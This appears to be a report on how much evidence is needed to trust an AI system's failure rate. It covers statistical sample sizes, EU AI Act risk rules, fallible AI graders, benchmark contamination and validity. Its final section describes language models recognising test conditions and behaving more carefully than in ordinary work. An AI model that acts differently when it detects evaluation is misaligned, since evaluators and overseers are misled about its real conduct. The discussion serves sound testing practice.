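A simulation in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) shows how the first two differ. As the number of cases rose from 50 to 5,000, the classifier's true error rate hardly changed, falling from about 23 to 22 per cent. But the average upper bound on that rate, at 95 per cent confidence, fell from 60 to 26 per cent. The extra cases mainly allowed a stronger claim about the classifier. An organisation that could tolerate 30 per cent errors would have needed the larger sample to show that the classifier was good enough. More testing would not have helped an organisation that could tolerate only 10 per cent, because the true error rate was more than twice that.

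A tool that passes a test at the 95 per cent confidence level is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to be sound. Suppose 1,000 tools are on sale and 100 are sound. If the test passes 5 per cent of the 900 unsound tools and 60 per cent of the sound ones, 45 unsound and 60 sound tools pass. The probability that a passing tool is sound is then 60/105, or about 57 per cent. That is enough if L equals B, but far too low if L is nine times B.

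Repeating a check adds little if every repetition makes the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine AI judges, from seven families of models, assessed examples from three datasets. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent votes. That ratio applies only to those models and tasks, but a supplier that reports agreement among nine AI graders should show that the graders don't share the same weaknesses.

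A bigger sample can't easily replace realistic evidence either. If the supplier tests the email tool on 100,000 messages to a bank, it can state a precise failure rate at a very high confidence level, but that rate describes messages from the bank's customers. The furniture retailer would learn more from a test on 500 of its own emails. High-stakes uses will often call for all three requirements, but an organisation should state each one separately so that a supplier can't offer a high confidence level in place of relevant evidence.

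### Who decides what is acceptable?

The AI Act does not set a tolerated failure rate or a confidence level for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they need numbers before they test. The risk remaining after all precautions must also be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges it.

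The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter on paper because it would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution. It cited the example of medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers consider the cost of reducing a risk. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to consider costs anyway and record them in a separate document.

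The proposal also left out EU medical device law's qualification that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without it, a provider might have to make a product useless to make it safer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite the example of an electrosurgical tool with its power turned down until it no longer works. Similarly, a sepsis alert that hardly ever goes off would cause few false alarms but help few patients.

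They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which relied on reasonableness. In negligence law, a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care may consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost and how much the precaution would reduce the activity's usefulness. These factors cover more than the simple rule, although courts rarely put numbers on them.

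The final Act adopted some of the Parliament's wording:

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's amendments | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
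| Weighing precautions against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Involving experts and affected groups | Not mentioned | "when relevant" | Not mentioned |

The final text addresses only part of the criticism. It drops "as far as possible" and covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost either, and many precautions are feasible but far too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would be workable only if other parts of the article limited it. The article now has some of those limits, but no explicit reasonableness test for the remaining risk.

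Legal scholars still disagree about how to read Article 9. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets it as requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from safety regulation that lets a provider leave out a precaution only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. If he is right, the law gives little weight to patients who would suffer because a useful sepsis alert was not available. Teichmann's reading is more workable, but the words "reasonably practicable" do not appear in the article.

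Technical standards may make the duty more concrete. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, describes EN 18228, a new standard that turns the Act's requirements into a process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. But such a process can require a provider to set a threshold without specifying what it should be. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that standards bodies should make this choice when fundamental rights are involved, because industry insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience of human rights. They want regulators to guide the decision and affected people to have a say in it.

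The provider knows the system best and could set the confidence threshold itself, but a lenient threshold saves it money. A hospital or benefits agency can demand a stricter one in its contract, though patients and applicants usually have no part in that negotiation. The case for deciding the threshold publicly is strongest where the people who bear the losses can't refuse the tool.

### A proposal to certify a failure rate

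Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, within which a system must behave consistently. Because these choices are value judgements, the authority would make them publicly and in advance. A statistical tool would then check the system, which would get a certificate only if the upper bound on its measured failure probability was no higher than δ. They model this on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation.

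The measuring tool, RoMA, does not need access to the inside of the system. It works in five steps:

1. Take an input that the system already classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian.
2. Make many copies with small random changes, none larger than ε.
3. Run the system on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these confidence figures follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transform them mathematically if they don't.
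5. Use the curve to estimate how often a random change would push a wrong answer above a set confidence level.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random set of correctly classified inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

In tests on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. That accuracy may be enough to tell a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one, but not to certify a failure rate of one in a billion, the aviation limit. In a separate test on text with typing errors, an estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points, an error that Levy and Perl consider highly accurate but that is 1.7 million times the aviation limit.

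The sampling margin raises the same difficulty. Levy and Perl apply their proposal to an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. By Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the margin to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, far more than anyone could collect. The limit is also a rate per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per altered image, and a camera takes many images an hour. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl report no test of a real braking system.

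More basically, robustness to small changes is different from the failure rate in use. RoMA starts with inputs that the system gets right, so it leaves out the inputs the system gets wrong. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 200 of 1,000 patients with sepsis. A tester takes the other 800, slightly alters their recorded temperatures and blood pressures, and finds that the alert fails on 0.1 per cent of the altered records. That is the robustness failure rate, but the alert misses at least 20 per cent of patients with sepsis. Software that never alerted anyone would get a perfect robustness score for patients without sepsis, because no small change would alter its answer.

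Robustness is also weak evidence that a system is fair. A benefits tool could give the same score when an applicant's income changes by a few euros, yet consistently select too many people born abroad. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate covers neither fairness nor inputs outside the agreed range, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

The method also relies on a bell curve, which often doesn't fit when the changes are typing errors in text given to a language model. When it doesn't, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the permitted changes until the curve fits, and stating which inputs the certificate leaves out. For the email tool, that could mean testing replacement words with similar meanings instead of typing errors, even though customers often make typing errors. Redefining the changes would also weaken the proposal's best feature, because the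 limits of the measuring tool would then partly determine what the authority requires.

A publicly chosen failure rate can be used without RoMA. An authority could, for example, set a maximum share of missed sepsis cases and require testers to count the misses among real patients. Choosing the figure would still be difficult, because aviation reached its limit through decades of expert deliberation and many uses of AI have no comparable history. Levy and Perl call for public deliberation to produce such figures but found no major jurisdiction that had begun it.

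## Calculating how many test cases are needed

Once an organisation has chosen a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level, it can calculate how many cases to test. The calculation is simplest when the system makes no mistakes in the test.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the cases it will meet in use. If a tester picks one of those cases at random, the system gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the tester picks *n* cases independently, the system gets all of them right with probability

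(1 − p)^n.

A bad system can therefore pass by luck, but a longer test makes this less likely. A system that fails on 1 per cent of cases has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without a failure, but just under a 5 per cent chance of completing 299. If a tester accepts only systems that complete 299 cases without a failure, a system this bad or worse will be accepted at most 5 times in 100, so the test has a 95 per cent confidence level.

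More generally, write the confidence level as 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 at 95 per cent. A clean test supports the claim that the failure rate is below *p* if (1 − p)^n is at most α, which means that

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

When *p* is small, this is roughly 3/p cases at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 per cent. The exact numbers are:

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean cases needed at 95% | Clean cases needed at 99% |
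|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent requires about 50 per cent more test cases, while making the tolerated failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards *n*. If the hospital wants to know how often its sepsis alert misses a patient with sepsis, patients without sepsis don't count. To support a miss rate below 5 per cent, the hospital needs 59 patients with sepsis, and the alert must catch all of them. If 2 per cent of monitored patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to go through about 2,950 records to find 59 who did.

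The test cases must also resemble those the system will handle in use, and in the same proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 per cent. With Germany's mix of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. A larger sample with the same mix would not have corrected either test result.

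### Allowing for some failures

Requiring a test with no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on 0.1 per cent of cases, a tenth of a 1 per cent limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 cases. The tester can reduce this risk by allowing a failure and testing more cases. If one failure is allowed, the test needs 473 cases instead of 299, and the good system's chance of rejection falls to about 8 per cent. If two failures are allowed, the test needs 628 cases.

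The tester has to choose the number of permitted failures before starting. Suppose a supplier plans a test of 299 cases, allowing no failures, but sees one failure and then extends the test to 473. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate now has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the supplier fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the repaired system is a different system and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

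The same reasoning works for systems that nobody expects to be nearly perfect. The furniture retailer's email tool made 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 5.2 per cent.

Testers should record the type of each failure as well as the total number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car's plans. It finds that records which don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. A hospital should likewise count missed cases and false alarms separately.

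### Testing each group separately

A test with no failures across all users is weak evidence about any one group. Suppose the benefits agency tests its fraud tool on 299 honest applicants, spread evenly over eight groups, and the tool wrongly selects none of them. Each group has only about 37 cases, which support the claim that its wrong-selection rate is below about 8 per cent, but no lower. A group with a true rate of 5 per cent would have a 15 per cent chance of producing no failures.

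To apply the 1 per cent limit to each of the eight groups, the agency needs 299 clean cases per group, or 2,392 in total. It should sample within each group, because a random sample of all applicants may contain very few people from a small group. If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of applicants, the agency would need to draw about 60,000 applications at random to get 299 from that group.

Requiring zero failures in all eight groups would often reject good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent in every group would pass all eight tests only about 9 per cent of the time. Allowing one failure per group raises this to about 50 per cent but requires 3,784 cases in total.

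The number of cases needed also depends on how the agency will use the results. If it will adopt the tool only when all eight groups pass, a tool that is bad for even one group still has at most a 5 per cent chance of being adopted. If it will use the tool for whichever groups pass, it has eight chances to wrongly approve the tool for a group. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it then needs about 505 clean cases per group, or 4,040 altogether.

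### From a clean test to a probability

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that a system which passes a test is sound, which the test's confidence level does not. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems, then uses the test result to update those probabilities. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the rate is below *p* is 1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1). For a rate of 1 per cent, this reaches 95 per cent after 298 clean cases, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. An assessor who starts with this belief and misreads "95 per cent confidence" as a probability is therefore almost right. But the belief is a strange one, since before any testing it gives the email tool only a 1 per cent chance of failing on fewer than 1 per cent of emails.

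Few people could state a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor names a goal ε that is stricter than the tolerated rate *p*, and the probability θ that the system meets this goal. Many sets of beliefs fit those two numbers, and the method uses the set that gives the lowest final confidence. After a clean test, the worst case is that the system either only just meets the goal or only just exceeds the tolerated rate, because those possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. The probability that the system is within the tolerated rate is then at least

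θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the retailer tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent and the supplier aimed for 0.1 per cent. If the retailer was 90 per cent sure before testing that the supplier had met its target, 83 test cases without a failure make it 95 per cent confident that the rate is within the 1 per cent limit. If it was 50 per cent sure, it needs 326 such cases, and if it was only 10 per cent sure, it needs 569. The method makes good use of earlier evidence, such as the tool's record at similar shops, but gives a supplier a reason to exaggerate that evidence. A buyer should ask what evidence supports the starting figure before accepting a shorter test.

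### When test results depend on each other

All these calculations assume that test results are independent, which is often untrue. Fifty emails about the same delayed lorry are closer to one case than to fifty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals *x*, the results are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster together, and so do successes. The probability of *n* clean results is

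(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If the failure rate is 1 per cent and half of all failures are followed by another, a tester needs 591 failure-free cases instead of 299. If λ is 1, every result matches the first, so a system with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of any length.

Assessors seldom know λ, so Salako and Zhao let them state how strongly they doubt that test results are independent, for example by giving a 5 per cent probability that results cluster. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. As more tests pass, this confidence first rises almost as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and falls towards zero.

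Good results can lower confidence if they are too good to be true. Suppose nobody believes that the email tool can get below one error in 1,000. Even at that rate, it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of handling 10,000 emails without an error. A tester who sees 10,000 clean results should suspect that the emails were too easy or that the grader missed errors, and another 10,000 clean results would strengthen that suspicion.

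Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000 at 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor assigns a 0.35 per cent probability to clustering, the same tests support only a rate below 1 in 10.

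Confidence does not eventually fall if the system might be fault-free, as a very simple nuclear shutdown system might be. A fault-free system would pass every test, so a long run of clean results is no longer suspicious. Confidence still has a ceiling, however long the test. With a 70 per cent prior probability that the system is fault-free and a 5 per cent probability of clustering, the ceiling is about 93 per cent.

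A few failures can also help, because they show that the test can detect failures and that the results are not all bound to be the same. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each further failure requires much more testing. This is not a reason to prefer a system that fails. These figures are the lowest confidence levels that the assessor's beliefs allow, and actual confidence may reasonably be higher. But they suggest that, after a long run without failures, an assessor may learn more from checking the test than from extending it.

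### Failures too rare to test for

Testing alone cannot practically show that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. The limit is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even if one critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

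Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor has no earlier evidence and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is 50 per cent. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure. Strong earlier evidence would shorten the test, but they doubt that anyone has enough. Suppose a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, far below the certainty that the aviation limit requires. A mathematical proof can also help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

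Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 time units took 70 times that long.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing a single copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

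They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But people often make the same mistakes. If joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system was over 300 times safer than it is. Measuring joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

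Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts ten times a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target. One that acts once a day needs 1.3 years, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. Many AI tools can also be tested much faster than they are used. For example, a computer can run a year of a shop's emails through a sorter in an afternoon. But somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this may take much longer than running the test.

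### Driverless cars and rare deaths

Road deaths are rare enough to make testing difficult, but not as rare as the failures aviation tolerates. In the United States, human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao and colleagues re-examined, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is lower.

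Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached that distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million miles without a driver. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, with a 5.2 per cent chance of none. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of 95 per cent confidence. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

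The conservative Bayesian method gives a wider range. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles without a death are enough for someone who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. Someone who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. A person would need to have been about 50 per cent sure for 271 million to be enough.

Mileage also isn't directly comparable between human-driven and self-driving cars. Human drivers travel on all kinds of roads, and their cars always have at least one person inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars have no occupants who could die in a crash, which lowers the death rate without making the driving any safer. The software also changes over time, so the total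 mileage combines many versions.

More common harms are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82 per cent reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that needed only about 50 million miles of driving to find that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely but don't prove it, because a rare fault at high speed could kill people while hardly affecting the number of injuries.

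### Where ordinary testing is practical

For most AI tools, the time needed to check the answers limits how much testing is practical. If a person takes a minute to check each email, it takes 50 hours to check the roughly 3,000 cases, all without a failure, needed to show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.01 per cent takes 500 hours, and 0.001 per cent takes 5,000, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Ordinary testing is therefore practical for failure rates down to about 0.1 per cent, and perhaps 0.01 per cent if a program can check the answers reliably.

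This is a rule of thumb. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini object to being credited with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but they note that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the checking of its results can be trusted.

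The number of patients may limit the hospital's testing before money does. If it treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, it could collect the 299 cases needed for a 1 per cent miss rate in about seven months. Collecting the 2,995 cases needed for a 0.1 per cent rate would take six years, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the software.

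## Checking whether the test measures the right thing

A larger sample makes a test result more precise, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, such as one that tries the furniture retailer's email tool on messages to a bank. That test lacks validity, the degree to which a test result supports a conclusion about real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) divides validity into three parts. Construct validity means a measure captures what its name implies. Internal validity means the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. External validity means the relationship also holds for the people and setting where the system will be used.

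The benefits agency's fraud tool could fall short on all three. If the supplier tested it against past investigations, the cases labelled "fraud" may include honest mistakes on the form. Offices with more investigators find more fraud, so a high score may partly reflect where an applicant lives. The records also cover only people caseworkers chose to investigate, who may differ from everyone else.

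Suppose the agency's records show fraud in 2 per cent of applications. It could be that 2 per cent of applicants commit fraud and investigators catch them all, or that 4 per cent do and investigators catch half. Another million records of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well. Mukundan and colleagues show that no amount of data can separate two explanations that predict the same data. The agency needs a different kind of evidence, such as a thorough audit of randomly chosen applications.

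### Test tasks unlike the real task

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can differ greatly from the work they are meant to represent. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review by Zhu and colleagues that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. The scoring program compared the final state of a database with the correct one, so the agent passed whenever the correct outcome was no change.

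A buyer can look for this fault by running the test on a system that obviously doesn't work. If 2 per cent of monitored patients develop sepsis, software that never raises an alert is correct for 98 per cent of them, so a supplier that reports 98 per cent accuracy hasn't shown that its software can detect sepsis.

Simulated users are another common shortcut. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the shopper. The simulated shoppers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them underestimated how well agents did on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The gap between simulated and real results averaged 11.7 points for speakers of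 Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation was less accurate for people developers may already overlook.

The retailer can fix this easily by testing on a few hundred of its own recent emails, chosen at random. These contain the right mix of topics, spelling mistakes and angry language, so nobody has to imitate it.

### Questions the model has seen before

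Language models learn from large collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured it in four models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after answering. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model then reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

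Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked items. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last among the four tested. Two of the others lost about 1.5 points each, and the fourth lost 5.

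The lower score does not measure ERNIE's true ability. Some of the leaked problems are easy enough for ERNIE to have solved without seeing them first, but the adjustment counts them all as wrong. On the other hand, the method misses items that a model remembers only roughly. The study shows that a public score can be badly inflated, but not exactly by how much.

Memory can also make a model look more adaptable than it is. The same researchers took 89 programming tasks that agents might know and tested two agents on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. The new versions may have been harder, which could explain part of the drop. But the result fits *Test of Time* (2025), which describes consistently lower scores in studies that paraphrased or altered benchmark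 questions.

Sensitivity to wording matters even if a model has never seen the test, because customers don't phrase their problems the way testers do. The retailer could write several versions of each test email and count how often the tool changes its choice of team. The versions should not count as separate emails in the sample size, because their results are not independent.

Private, recent cases largely avoid contamination, at least for the first test. If the supplier gets the emails back and adjusts the tool until it sorts them correctly, the retailer needs new emails for the next test.

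### Graders that make mistakes

Testers often use a language model to judge whether each output is a failure because it can check thousands of outputs cheaply. But its mistakes change the measured failure rate.

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly leaves alone. Let *r* be the true failure rate. The grader flags some real failures and also raises some false alarms, so

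observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *r* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 2 per cent of outputs, with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The true failure rate is 0.01 / 0.69, or about 1.4 per cent. In that case, 10,000 outputs would include about 145 real failures, of which the grader would catch 101 and miss 44. It would also flag 99 acceptable outputs, so nearly half of its 200 flags would be false alarms.

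Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The paper estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also checked, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

The extra uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If the specificity in the example were 98.5 per cent instead of 99, the true failure rate would be about 0.7 per cent, half the earlier figure. If the specificity were 98 per cent, the true failure rate would be zero. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 1,500 acceptable outputs.

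The correction is also unreliable if the grader is weak or if its accuracy differs between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. This is the denominator of the formula, so a small value magnifies errors in the other figures. On biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.38 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's figures to correct the other's results could make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. A supplier should measure its grader on outputs from the system it is selling.

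### What a poor grader does to a clean test

A grader that misses failures also weakens a test in which it finds none. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 clean cases with a perfect grader. Suppose the grader never raises a false alarm but misses 30 per cent of failures. A system that fails on 0.1 per cent of cases then gets flagged on only 0.07 per cent of them, and the number of clean cases needed is

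ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0007) ≈ 4,280.

This assumes the tester knows the sensitivity exactly. If it could be as low as 60 per cent, the test needs about 4,990 cases.

False alarms are more damaging. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable outputs would flag about 43 of 4,280 outputs from a faultless system. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a pass-or-fail test that allows for such mistakes and for uncertainty about how often the grader makes them. With this grader and a failure-rate limit of 0.1 per cent, the paper's formula implies that people would first have to check more than 50,000 acceptable outputs to give a faultless system at least a 50 per cent chance of passing. Checking the original 2,995 cases by hand would be easier.

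A simpler solution is for people to recheck every flagged output. This removes most of the false alarms with little effort, but it doesn't find the failures the grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also need to check some outputs the grader passed, or give the grader known failures and count how many it catches.

### When the experts disagree

All of these corrections assume that people can supply the right answer. In some fields people disagree, and the percentage of answers on which they agree can understate how much. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, an AI grader agreed with human annotators on 78 to 87 per cent of answers. But two graders who each call 90 per cent of answers harmful would agree on 82 per cent by chance. Statisticians therefore use measures on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On one of these, the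 AI grader scored only 0.33 to 0.39.

Human experts can do worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental-health questions. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately rated each answer on eight five-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of any harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was unusually large for answers about suicide and self-harm. The paper reports this as the largest disagreement, but its table shows a very slightly larger one for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

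The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One gave a good mark for "boundaries" only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't present itself as therapy. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases. An average of 3 would represent neither view, and adding a hundred raters would only give a more precise average of incompatible standards.

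Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would judge such answers. The agreement score also falls when the answers differ little in quality, so a low score doesn't always mean that raters disagree strongly. Still, two suppliers that each relied on a different one of these psychiatrists could have reported very different results.

Agreement can be much higher when the scoring guide asks about specific behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using questions such as whether the chatbot directly asked about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk. Their agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.147 overall for the three psychiatrists on a version of the same measure. AI graders using the guide still missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings that clinicians had classed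 as potentially very harmful.

Most of the researchers and all of the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the guide, and the clinicians received feedback between batches, so outsiders might agree less. Agreement on a guide also doesn't prove that it covers everything that matters for safety. But the contrast suggests that "Was this answer safe?" is a poor question for a grader, and that a tester should first decide which behaviour counts as a failure. If the experts can't settle on one definition, the tester should report the failure rate under each one instead of averaging.

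### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when a task looks like a test, for example because it contains an invented company name, an oddly tidy set of files or a question in the style of a known benchmark. The model might take more care than usual, or avoid an action it would take in ordinary work. A clean result then shows only how the model behaves during tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

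The risk that a system will behave differently during a test depends on what the system can do. A sepsis alert that applies a fixed formula to temperature and blood pressure gives the same score whether or not anyone is testing it. An agent that reads documents and chooses its own actions has far more opportunity to notice a test and behave differently. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real cases and the normal working software. They can then compare the results with records of ordinary use.

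### How much testing is proportionate

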